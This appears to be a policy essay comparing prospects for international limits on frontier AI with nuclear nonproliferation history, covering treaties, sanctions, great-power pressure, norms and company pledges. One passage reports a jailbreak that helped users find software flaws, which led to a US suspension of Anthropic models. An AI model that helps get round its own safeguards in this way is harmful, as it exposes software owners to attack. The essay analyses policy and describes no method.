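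Countries at UN talks on autonomous weapons met in November and agreed to more talks, but not to an accord. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord. Government experts will recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries had backed regulation, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it.

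Majority voting and consensus produced different answers to the same question within two months. The states that wanted rules could issue a clear demand by majority vote without the main arms producers, while those producers stayed in the consensus process, whose result does not yet require anything of them.

### Participation against depth

The table lists these texts roughly from least to most demanding. The order is a matter of judgement because the texts also differ in subject.

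| Text | Participation | United States, China and Russia | What it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 86 countries | US and China joined | No concrete commitments |
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | US and China joined | Shared concern and more talks |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | US and Russia against | Informal talks in Geneva |
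| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | US joined; China did not | Work on defining severe risks |
| Geneva decision on autonomous weapons, 2026 | Consensus in a convention of 128 members | None blocked it | Two years' work on an accord of undecided legal force |
| US-led military declaration, 2023 | More than 50 countries | US only | Voluntary testing, training and oversight |
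| REAIM text from A Coruña, 2026 | 45 countries | None | 20 voluntary principles, including some sharing of information |
| UN resolution on nuclear command, 2025 | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstaining | US and Russia against | Human control, with no legal force |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | At least 19 countries and the EU | US signed; China and Russia could not | Legal duties once in force, but not for defence or national security |

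The United States and China have joined only AI agreements that require little of them. They have also declined several such agreements, and nobody has yet offered them one on frontier AI that would require much, so their record does not show whether stricter terms would drive them away.

Whether the United States joins an agreement has depended more on the administration in office than on the terms. Joe Biden's administration signed the Bletchley declaration, the Council of Europe convention and the first two REAIM texts. Donald Trump's administration refused the Paris declaration, opposed the UN resolutions and did not sign in A Coruña, but then signed in New Delhi. China has been more willing to join general declarations than military ones. The depth of an agreement may well matter to both countries, but there are too few cases to separate its effect from those of domestic politics, the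 choice of host and US-China relations.

Britain, France, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine all endorsed the A Coruña text, and all have serious military uses for AI, so the signatories were not only states with little stake in the technology. But the text didn't oblige them to stop doing anything. Their signatures are therefore good evidence only that such states will endorse a list of good practices, and not that they would join an agreement that restricted them.

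These agreements are weak evidence of how the leading powers would treat a real limit. There are about a dozen texts, many involve the same governments, and most have no legal force. None limits the development of frontier AI. No one has tested whether the United States or China would accept a burdensome restriction if the other accepted it too and inspectors could verify compliance. A government might reasonably refuse to restrain itself alone but still agree to a mutual limit.

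The shallow terms also have a technical explanation. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that nuclear inspection rests on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check, and that no comparable method yet exists for detecting whether an AI system will do harm. They suggest that it may be too early for formal arms control, and that governments could start with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of agreed limits. On that view, the modest promise at A Coruña to share information was a sensible start. That makes the absence of the United States and China more discouraging, because they passed up a first step that would have required little of them.

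### A ban without the states it is aimed at

Governments that want strong rules on AI could write their own ban without waiting for the leading powers. A large group of states without nuclear weapons did this with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which they adopted in 2017 and which came into force in January 2021. According to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, members may not develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let another state station them on their territory. Unlike the NPT, the treaty makes no exception for the five recognised nuclear powers.

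No nuclear-armed state has joined. When the treaty's first review conference ended on 4 December 2026, the treaty had 75 members, and another 26 states had signed without ratifying. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. None of the European countries that host American nuclear weapons has joined either. Nearly all the members had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. This is a very clear case of selection, because the treaty would require drastic changes from the nine but changed little for the states that accepted it.

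The arsenals have not shrunk in response. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) cites the president of the General Assembly as saying that more than 12,000 warheads remain and that the total will probably grow. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, leaving those arsenals without a binding limit for the first time since 1972.

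The treaty's defenders reply that it was never going to disarm anyone in its first few years. They say it works by stigma, because as more states outlaw nuclear weapons, governments find it harder to defend having them or relying on an ally's. Melissa Parke, head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, says in PeaceLink's *Proibizione armi nucleari* that the growing membership increases the pressure on nuclear states and their allies. She told reporters at the review conference that the treaty was already having an effect. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had widened its law on compensation for victims.

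Those decisions matter to the people concerned, as does the conference's scheme to match communities harmed by testing with offers of help. But they deal with damage from past explosions, and neither government gave up a weapon. Veterans in both countries had campaigned for redress long before the treaty existed, so how much credit the treaty deserves is uncertain.

The argument from stigma is hard to refute because it sets no date by which the pressure should work, and six years is a short time to judge it. The NPT also looked weak at first, but the two superpowers backed it and could press their allies to join. The members of the prohibition treaty have no such leverage over the states they want to change.

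A ban on superintelligence would start from the same position if only states without frontier developers signed it. It might still influence opinion, and it could commit some countries before they had anything to lose. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a different kind of ban in Persuasion. The United States would first prohibit superintelligence at home, then assemble a coalition that would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to deter anyone outside it. That plan would require far more of governments than anything they have signed so far, and it depends on the United States going first. Without the Americans, the coalition would have much less to threaten outsiders with, and the two countries most likely to build superintelligence would both be outside it.

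## Pressure from the great powers

Unlike the members of the prohibition treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union could press other states hard during the Cold War, because their allies relied on them for defence and often for arms, loans and reactor fuel.

### How a patron stopped a weapons programme

A patron state, which a weaker client depends on for its security, first had to find out about the client's nuclear weapons programme, usually through its intelligence services or by noticing an order for sensitive equipment. Its officials then told the client, mostly in private, what it would lose by carrying on. If the client gave way, the patron renewed or strengthened its protection, which reduced the client's need for a bomb. A threat alone could backfire, because a frightened state that expects to be abandoned has another reason to arm itself.

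South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after President Richard Nixon withdrew about 20,000 American troops from the country. It also arranged to buy a French plant to extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. India's nuclear test in 1974 led American officials to examine such purchases more closely, and they soon realised that the plant was meant for the weapons programme. They warned South Korea that it was risking American support for its civilian reactors, and ultimately the whole security relationship. South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976. When President Jimmy Carter announced a year later that he would withdraw American ground troops, South Korean officials began to hint that they might reconsider. Carter suspended the withdrawal in 1979, and the programme ended soon afterwards under a new government that badly wanted American approval.

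Taiwan started work on nuclear weapons after China's first nuclear test in 1964. In 1976 and 1977 American officials confronted its leaders over secret plutonium work, and Taiwan promised to stop and closed a laboratory. Its power stations ran on American fuel, and its armed forces needed American weapons. But the United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan after recognising the government in Beijing in 1979, and some of the work quietly resumed in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States. American officials then insisted that Taiwan shut the research reactor that could have supplied its plutonium, and Taiwan did so.

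The *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval republished adds market access to the list of American inducements in these two cases. Taiwan had belonged to the NPT since 1970 and South Korea since 1975, so membership had not ended either country's interest in nuclear weapons, despite what Solingen's dating of their decisions suggests. Both returned to the idea when American protection looked less certain. The pressure therefore had to continue for more than a decade, and in Taiwan it depended on a spy in the relevant laboratory.

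### Pakistan and the patron's other priorities

Pakistan's leaders wanted the bomb more than South Korea's or Taiwan's did. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who started the programme in the 1970s, had said that his people would eat grass or leaves if they had to. The United States nevertheless had some influence, and in April 1979 Carter cut off most aid after American intelligence found that Pakistan was building a plant to enrich uranium.

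Eight months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed to send weapons through Pakistan to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 the Reagan administration offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid over six years and agreed to sell it F-16 fighters. Congress suspended the sanctions law for Pakistan. In 1985 Congress tried to restore a limit by requiring the president to certify every year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device. Presidents Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush signed the certificates until 1990, when Bush refused. By then the Soviet army had left Afghanistan and Pakistan could build a bomb. Pakistan tested several in 1998.

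American officials knew about Pakistan's nuclear programme throughout, so detection had worked, but they put the war in Afghanistan first. Pakistan could also turn to China, which reportedly gave it a weapon design in the early 1980s. Pakistan never faced steady pressure, so we can't know whether it would have stopped a government so determined.

### Why sanctions look worse than they are

Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of American sanctions has stopped some governments from starting nuclear weapons programmes. Governments consider the risk of sanctions before they start, and those that depend heavily on the United States for trade or defence and believe the threat don't go ahead. These successes are missing from any list of states that the United States has punished for seeking nuclear weapons. Most of the states on such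 a list carried on despite the sanctions, but they were mostly isolated and had little to lose.

Suppose that 20 states are considering building nuclear weapons and that 15 of them depend on the United States. The threat of sanctions keeps all 15 from starting. The other five start weapons programs, the United States sanctions them, and one gives up its program. Counting only the cases in which sanctions were imposed gives a success rate of one in five, although American pressure stopped 16 of the 20 states.

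Miller's statistics, which cover 1950 to 2000, fit this explanation. Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made sanctions on nuclear programmes much more likely, and since then the states that depended most on the United States have rarely started such programmes. South Korea and Taiwan also fit, because both started theirs before the laws existed. This timing is the strongest part of the argument, because if dependent states held back only because they felt protected, they should have held back just as much before the laws. But the evidence for deterrence, like the evidence for the treaty itself, is the absence of new programmes, and Miller cannot attribute all of that to sanctions because exporters were tightening their controls and NPT membership was growing in the same years.

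### Collusion between the superpowers

A client under pressure from one great power can look for help from another, but this seldom happened. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, describes the regime as collusion between the superpowers to keep newcomers out. Each had an interest in holding back its own dependents, provided that the other did the same. The usual account of the NPT, as a bargain over civilian technology and disarmament, does not explain why clients so seldom looked to another great power for help.

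Germany, the case that worried Soviet leaders most, shows how the two superpowers reached that position. According to *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020), John F. Kennedy's secretary of state thought the Soviet Union might go to war over an independent West German bomb. After the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers used the 1963 test ban treaty to reach a mostly unwritten understanding that West Germany would stay non-nuclear and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. The United States agreed to keep a large force in West Germany more or less permanently. This guaranteed West Germany's security, but it also served as a threat, because West Germany risked losing those troops if it took any step towards a bomb.

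The two governments then made concessions to get the NPT itself. Cameron describes how the United States quietly dropped its plan for a jointly crewed NATO missile fleet. In return, the Soviet Union stopped demanding wording that would have banned NATO's existing arrangements, under which allied crews trained to deliver American weapons in wartime. Both sides finally compromised in 1966 because of evidence that India was heading towards a bomb. Many of their allies resented the result and feared that the superpowers meant to run the world together.

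Cameron also reports research by Dane Swango that casts doubt on the idea of a bargain. The treaty let members keep working with non-members on civilian nuclear projects, and American officials were reluctant to give members extra help or to cut off important holdouts such as Brazil. If access to civilian technology had been the main reason to join, American officials would probably have been stricter.

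Great-power collusion worked only against weaker states. Kennedy's national security adviser called a Chinese bomb the greatest single threat to the status quo, but the United States could not deter China from building one and decided not to attack. The Soviet Union, which had been China's patron, ended its nuclear help in 1959. China finished the work alone and tested a bomb in 1964, when the CIA still considered the country close to "the margin of bare subsistence".

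### Third states that depend on American AI

Pressure therefore worked best when the target depended on its patron, the patron put the issue ahead of its other aims, and no rival great power offered an alternative. In AI, the first condition holds for most of the world. Judith Dada's *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot* puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at 5% and America's at more than 75%. The EU relies on foreign suppliers for over 80% of its key digital products, services and intellectual property, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. An American government could, in principle, tell such countries that they would get chips, cloud services and models only if they joined an AI agreement.

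On 12 June 2026 the United States showed how quickly it could cut off foreign access to American AI models. It ordered the developer Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The two were the same underlying model, available to the public as Fable with full safeguards and to a limited group as Mythos with some safeguards removed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

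Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that would help users find flaws in software. The company said that the technique it had seen was minor and that other public models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that view. Fortune (2026) reported that two weeks later the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The government lifted all the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote in a letter reported by DW that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them.

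So the government did get concessions by withholding something valuable, but it got them from an American company. It asked nothing of other countries and offered them nothing. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the episode the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. As a precedent for pressuring other countries, it shows only that the government has the means to do so and that they are blunt. The measure was meant for foreigners but shut out every American customer for more than two weeks. That disruption would make the threat hard to carry out often, though better checks on users' identity would reduce it.

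Foreign governments still took it as a warning. A spokesman for the European Commission said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that Europe needed more technological sovereignty. Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* reported that the order had united European leaders in wanting their own frontier models. Four months later, Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, still described the brief shutoff as increasing Europe's desire for independence.

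Researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* disagreed about how Europe could respond. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Fable 5 and should instead secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Jonas Geiping, at a research institute in Tübingen, said that the French developer Mistral had fallen far behind and that Europe lacked large data centres and enough electricity.

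Dada would combine the two approaches. She wants Europe to support its own laboratories and, in case they fail, to form a coalition of middle powers that each control part of the supply chain. The Netherlands, for example, makes the machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea makes a type of memory that the chips need. Taiwan had nothing comparable to bargain with in the 1970s. Today it fabricates almost all of the most advanced AI chips, so an American threat to abandon it would endanger America's own supply. Other countries depend heavily on the United States for AI, but the United States also partly depends on them, so American pressure is less one-sided than it was in the nuclear cases.

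European companies have been less worried than their governments. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's national research centre, told Raconteur that most of them currently put productivity and fast adoption ahead of sovereignty. Raconteur's examples of European firms signing cloud deals with American suppliers date from May, before the suspension, so they are weak evidence of how firms reacted to it. Still, replacing American AI would take years, and the United States would keep its leverage while Europe remained dependent.

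The greater loss may be to the credibility of the offer that has to accompany a threat. South Korea could give up its nuclear programme because it believed, most of the time, that American troops would stay. A country that agreed not to build frontier AI in exchange for access to American models would have to believe that the access would continue. It now knows that the supplier can end that access in an evening over a dispute that doesn't involve the country. If an American government wanted to offer access as part of a bargain, the agreement would probably have to limit the government's power to withdraw it.

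### Whether the United States and China would act together

Clients can also turn to Chinese models, many of which are capable and have published weights that anyone can download and run. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that open Chinese models account for more than a third of the business use of AI models through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many different models. Withholding an American model may therefore send customers to a Chinese one. The State Department treats Chinese models as competitors for clients and has instructed American embassies to publicise their dangers.

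The superpowers colluded to stop the spread of nuclear weapons because both expected to lose influence if smaller states got them. The United States and China may share a narrower interest in AI. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations gives the example of a terrorist group using a model to develop a biological weapon, which would threaten both countries. But it argues that the Chinese government cares most about falling further behind the United States. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was due to discuss safety protocols, testing standards and an emergency channel with a Chinese vice premier. Earlier talks between the two men had produced few tangible results, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

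The two governments might restrict the supply even without an agreement. MacCarthy writes that China is moving towards limiting its most capable models to approved users, much as the United States now decides who may use American ones. Each government fears that the other, given access to its models, would use them to attack it. If both kept their best systems at home, third states would have fewer alternatives, and a joint policy towards newcomers would need less trust than it does today. Such a policy would also leave the two countries racing each other, as the NPT left the United States and the Soviet Union.

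### Racers without a patron

The United States and China are the states whose restraint matters most, and neither depends on a protector that could order it to stop. But China depends on American technology and foreign trade, and in October 2026 Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib proposed using that dependence to obtain a mutual slowdown. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026), they argue that China will refuse any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get China to accept a deal that binds both countries.

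They published the proposal a few weeks after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development. It would require less of China than the United States required of South Korea, since China could keep its AI industry and its rival would slow down too. In Miller's terms, though, China is a poor target for threats of sanctions. Those threats deterred dependent states before they had started nuclear weapons programs, and China has been racing to develop AI for years. It is much more like the determined states that kept building weapons under sanctions.

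China's ability to retaliate is a more immediate problem. When Donald Trump started a trade war in 2025, China hit back so effectively that he backed down, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. China's response included a licensing system for rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Heidi Crebo-Rediker said at a CFR briefing that the system was extreme and applied far beyond China's borders, much as American export controls do. The two countries then agreed to a truce that suspended it. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, says he thinks the United States still has the stronger position because it depends less on China's economy than China does on the world's. He may be right about overall dependence, but a shortage of one essential metal can hurt sooner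 than a general loss of trade.

A threat to severely restrict trade would also require an American government that put AI restraint ahead of its other dealings with China. The Trump administration has mostly done the opposite. During the truce it held back from new export controls or sanctions, even in response to Chinese cyberespionage, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). It had already let American firms resume some sales of AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). Bessent spent months pushing for tighter rules on Chinese access to American chips while Trump courted Xi Jinping. Bessent got the rules in November 2026, after a scandal over chips diverted to China and just before a summit at which Trump did not plan to raise the issue. Chinese officials who remember the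 2025 climbdown could reasonably doubt that a president would accept a second trade war to slow AI.

Critics of pressure also say that it pushes the target towards self-sufficiency, and recent Chinese policy supports this view. After the United States reopened sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million for 2026, but their government reportedly said it would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances. In *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, Esposito and Sergi (2026) attribute this decision to industrial policy. The end of Soviet nuclear help in 1959 is a discouraging precedent, because China was far poorer then and still had a bomb within five years.

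But gentler treatment might not have kept China dependent. GZERO Media points out that China has invested heavily in its own chips even while buying and smuggling American ones. If the Chinese government intends to replace foreign suppliers anyway, American leverage is shrinking whether or not anyone uses it, which is a reason to make the threat soon. McFaul adds that cutting economic ties permanently would end that leverage. The United States would therefore do best to threaten trade once, attach the threat to a specific deal, and restore normal terms promptly if China agreed.

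China would also have to believe that the demand was really about safety. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who saw both sides of the American debate about slowing down as attempts to contain China. It appeared in the Global Times, a state newspaper, so it is partly propaganda. But if the Chinese government holds that view, a threat to its trade will only confirm it. An American offer to slow down first, even briefly, might do more to change that view.

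Such an offer may set the United States back less than people assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They do this by learning from American models, copying proven methods and obtaining American data and secrets. If American companies delayed releasing each new model by six more months, their Chinese competitors would be learning from material six months older, and the real gap might hardly change. Limits on compute would use up part of the lead. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate without waiting for a deal. Scher and colleagues were less hopeful, since they expected a Chinese company to catch up within six months of an American halt. Both estimates put the margin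 at months, so a slowdown meant to last for years would still need China's consent.

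## Norms against building or using a technology

Sweden, Argentina and Brazil all worked on technology that could have given them nuclear weapons. All three decided not to build them, although none relied on a protector that could order it to stop. Many scholars explain this kind of restraint by norms, or shared beliefs about how a respectable state behaves.

The nuclear taboo is a norm against using nuclear weapons, and it mainly restrains the nine states that have them. It is easily confused with the nonproliferation norm, which is against acquiring the weapons at all. Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, applies the phrase "nuclear taboo" to the stigma on governments that consider operating outside the NPT, which belongs to the nonproliferation norm. The difference matters for AI because a norm against harmful uses would let everyone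 keep building more capable systems. That would not satisfy people who fear losing control of a system, since loss of control could begin during training or testing.

### The taboo on use

*The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), by the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, makes the best-known case that a taboo restrains the use of nuclear weapons. The United States did not use them in Korea, in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991, although none of the enemies it was openly fighting had any. Fear of retaliation therefore explains less than one might expect, though American officials did worry about Soviet reprisals in the first two wars. Tannenwald argues that protest movements and non-nuclear governments made the weapon so repugnant that using it became politically damaging, and that officials later came to reject its use without much calculation. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state,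 John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo would somehow have to be destroyed, which suggests that it was already constraining them.

Other scholars think the restraint is more conditional. T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), describes a tradition that leaders keep largely to protect their reputations and might break in an emergency. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested American opinion in *Atomic Aversion* (2013) by asking people to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when the two were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. Presidents may be more cautious than survey respondents, but the public's aversion is a weak taboo if it fades this quickly when the weapon looks useful.

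### The norm against acquiring the bomb

In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that every country physically able to build the bomb had done so. Having the bomb was seen as the mark of a great power. A norm against acquiring it had to change that view, attach some stigma to trying, and give its opponents in each country something to appeal to.

In Maria Rost Rublee's account of Japan and Egypt, as Potter reports it, the NPT changed how much value elites in both countries saw in nuclear weapons, and the commitment to the treaty then became entrenched as officials acquired budgets and careers that depended on it.

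Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt date the change in prestige to 1961, when the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Older states were used to assuming they could have whatever arms were standard at the time. States that became independent after the resolution tended to see not having nuclear weapons as part of being a good international citizen. Müller and Schmidt also find that the share of states with nuclear weapons activities fell after 1960. This is weaker evidence of a change in attitudes than it looks, because decolonisation was adding dozens of poor states to the total, and the share would have fallen even if no state had changed its mind.

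Better evidence comes from how states behaved when they broke the norm. India called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion, and Israel has never openly admitted to having the bomb. Both governments seem to have thought that an open claim would harm them, but the norm did not stop either of them.

Realists explain what states do mainly by their need for security, and they give norms little role in explaining why states forgo nuclear weapons. The simplest version of their theory predicts that when one state builds the bomb, its rivals will build their own, but only nine states have nuclear weapons. In *Power versus Prudence* (2000), Paul revised the theory, arguing that a state in a fairly calm region gains little from the bomb and may frighten its neighbours into arming, so a prudent government does not build one. His cases include Sweden, Argentina and Brazil.

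### Sweden, Argentina and Brazil

American intelligence predicted in 1957 that Sweden would produce its first weapons in about 1961. Sweden had begun secret research in 1945, and in the 1950s its military commanders openly asked for small nuclear weapons to use against a Soviet invasion. The governing Social Democrats disagreed among themselves, and their women's federation publicly opposed the bomb in 1956. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, kept postponing the decision while allowing research that preserved the option. By the mid-1960s the commanders had lost interest too, because the money would have come from the budget for aircraft and other conventional forces. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968.

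Moral opposition caused the delay, and cost was a large part of why Sweden decided against the bomb. Sweden also had less need for one because its planners expected a Soviet attack to be part of a wider war in which NATO would also be fighting. The opposition began twelve years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have inspired it, but the emerging norm may still have made the decision harder to reverse. In the early 1960s Sweden campaigned for a test ban and for a club of states without nuclear weapons, so building a bomb would have contradicted its own diplomacy.

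Argentina and Brazil fit the norm account less well. Both rejected the NPT as discriminatory. The treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone opened for signature in 1967 but was not fully in force for either country until 1994. In the meantime, Argentina secretly built a uranium enrichment plant, which it announced in 1983, and Brazil's armed forces ran a secret nuclear programme. Historians still disagree about whether Argentina ever meant to build a bomb.

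The rivalry between Argentina and Brazil began to ease under military rule. The two governments settled a dispute over river dams in 1979 and agreed to cooperate on nuclear energy a year later. The civilian governments that took office in Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985 wanted control over their generals and better access to foreign credit and technology. Their presidents visited each other's enrichment plants. In 1990 Brazil's president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a shaft that the air force had apparently dug for a nuclear test, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, after both had already made their most important decisions about nuclear restraint.

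Paul's realism explains why neither country needed the bomb, but not why the generals took so long to recognize that. The change of government explains the timing better. The norm gave both countries a respectable way to stop and perhaps a reason not to start again. A larger set of case studies suggests roughly the same thing. In Potter's summary, most of 13 studies prepared for the Center for Nonproliferation Studies found little evidence that norms alone explain why states sought or gave up the bomb. Belarus comes closest to an exception. Its leader after the Soviet collapse, Stanislav Shushkevich, was a nuclear physicist who considered the weapons left on his territory immoral and had little interest in keeping them.

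### What AI has in place of Hiroshima and the treaty

Norms about AI would have to form without most of these supports. The nuclear taboo grew from what people learned about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. None of the AI incidents of 2026 has had a comparable effect, so people warning about AI have to rely on explanation, which is less persuasive than photographs of a burned city.

Leadership in AI still carries prestige. A country could see its lack of nuclear weapons as a virtue, but a country without frontier AI mostly sees itself as behind. Vladimir Putin predicted that the power leading in AI would dominate the world, and according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Donald Trump answered calls for a slowdown in September 2026 with "whoever wins AI wins". Companies also advertise the qualities that frighten their critics. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone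 to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was received as a leap towards artificial general intelligence.

Because AI has valuable civilian uses, any norm would have to apply to particular systems or practices. Asterisk suggests norms against deploying systems that have clear routes to misuse or could escape human control. People would first have to agree on which systems those are. Breaches would also be harder to spot than a nuclear explosion, because a data centre training its own successor looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*

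The staff of AI companies are probably best placed to play the role that domestic opponents of nuclear weapons played in Sweden. They understand the systems, their employers need them, and they can leave. But they have no treaty to appeal to, only their employer's policies, which the employer can rewrite.

### What the new pledges commit anyone to

Public appeals for limits on AI have mostly asked people other than their signatories to act. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that should never be allowed. The signatories made no commitments about their own work, and governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

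In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the United States to back an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, in which AI systems help to build their successors. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause. No signatory pledged to refuse any work. The letter still showed employers how many of their staff were worried and made it easier for others to object later.

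The heads of AI companies have been more willing to sign warnings about AI than calls to restrict it. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* reports that the leaders of all the major AI companies backed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction, which did not call for restrictions. None had signed a 2025 statement calling for restrictions on developing superintelligence.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like that of employees. Companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training.

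Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right", which did not commit xAI to anything, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. The American and Chinese governments, which matter most, were hostile.

Two weeks later the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have:

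- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. Nothing in its four layers limits what a company may train or release. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder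 among those who attended without signing. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which fairly describes a norm. The accord may also give auditors and board committees a stake in it, and they could defend its practices much as the officials Rublee describes defended the NPT.

Anthropic made a second set of promises on 30 November. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its security and safety work were not ready. It is also trying out a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research to make the next one more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

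However, Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic had written the original promise itself and believed in the danger it addressed, so it should have been the company most likely to keep such a promise under competition.

### Whether a norm among a few companies can last

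Norms can spread much faster among companies than among states, because there are few leading developers and they hire from the same pool of people. The NPT came about 25 years after Hiroshima, whereas OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators within days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes one way norms spread between companies. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He is not a neutral witness, but the mechanism is plausible. It also resembles a Cold War idea that McNamara recommends for AI, in which one power voluntarily takes the first step and keeps pressing the others to follow.

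But a practice can weaken as it spreads. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the promise on evaluators but says the companies are not giving evaluators the full access that employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property.

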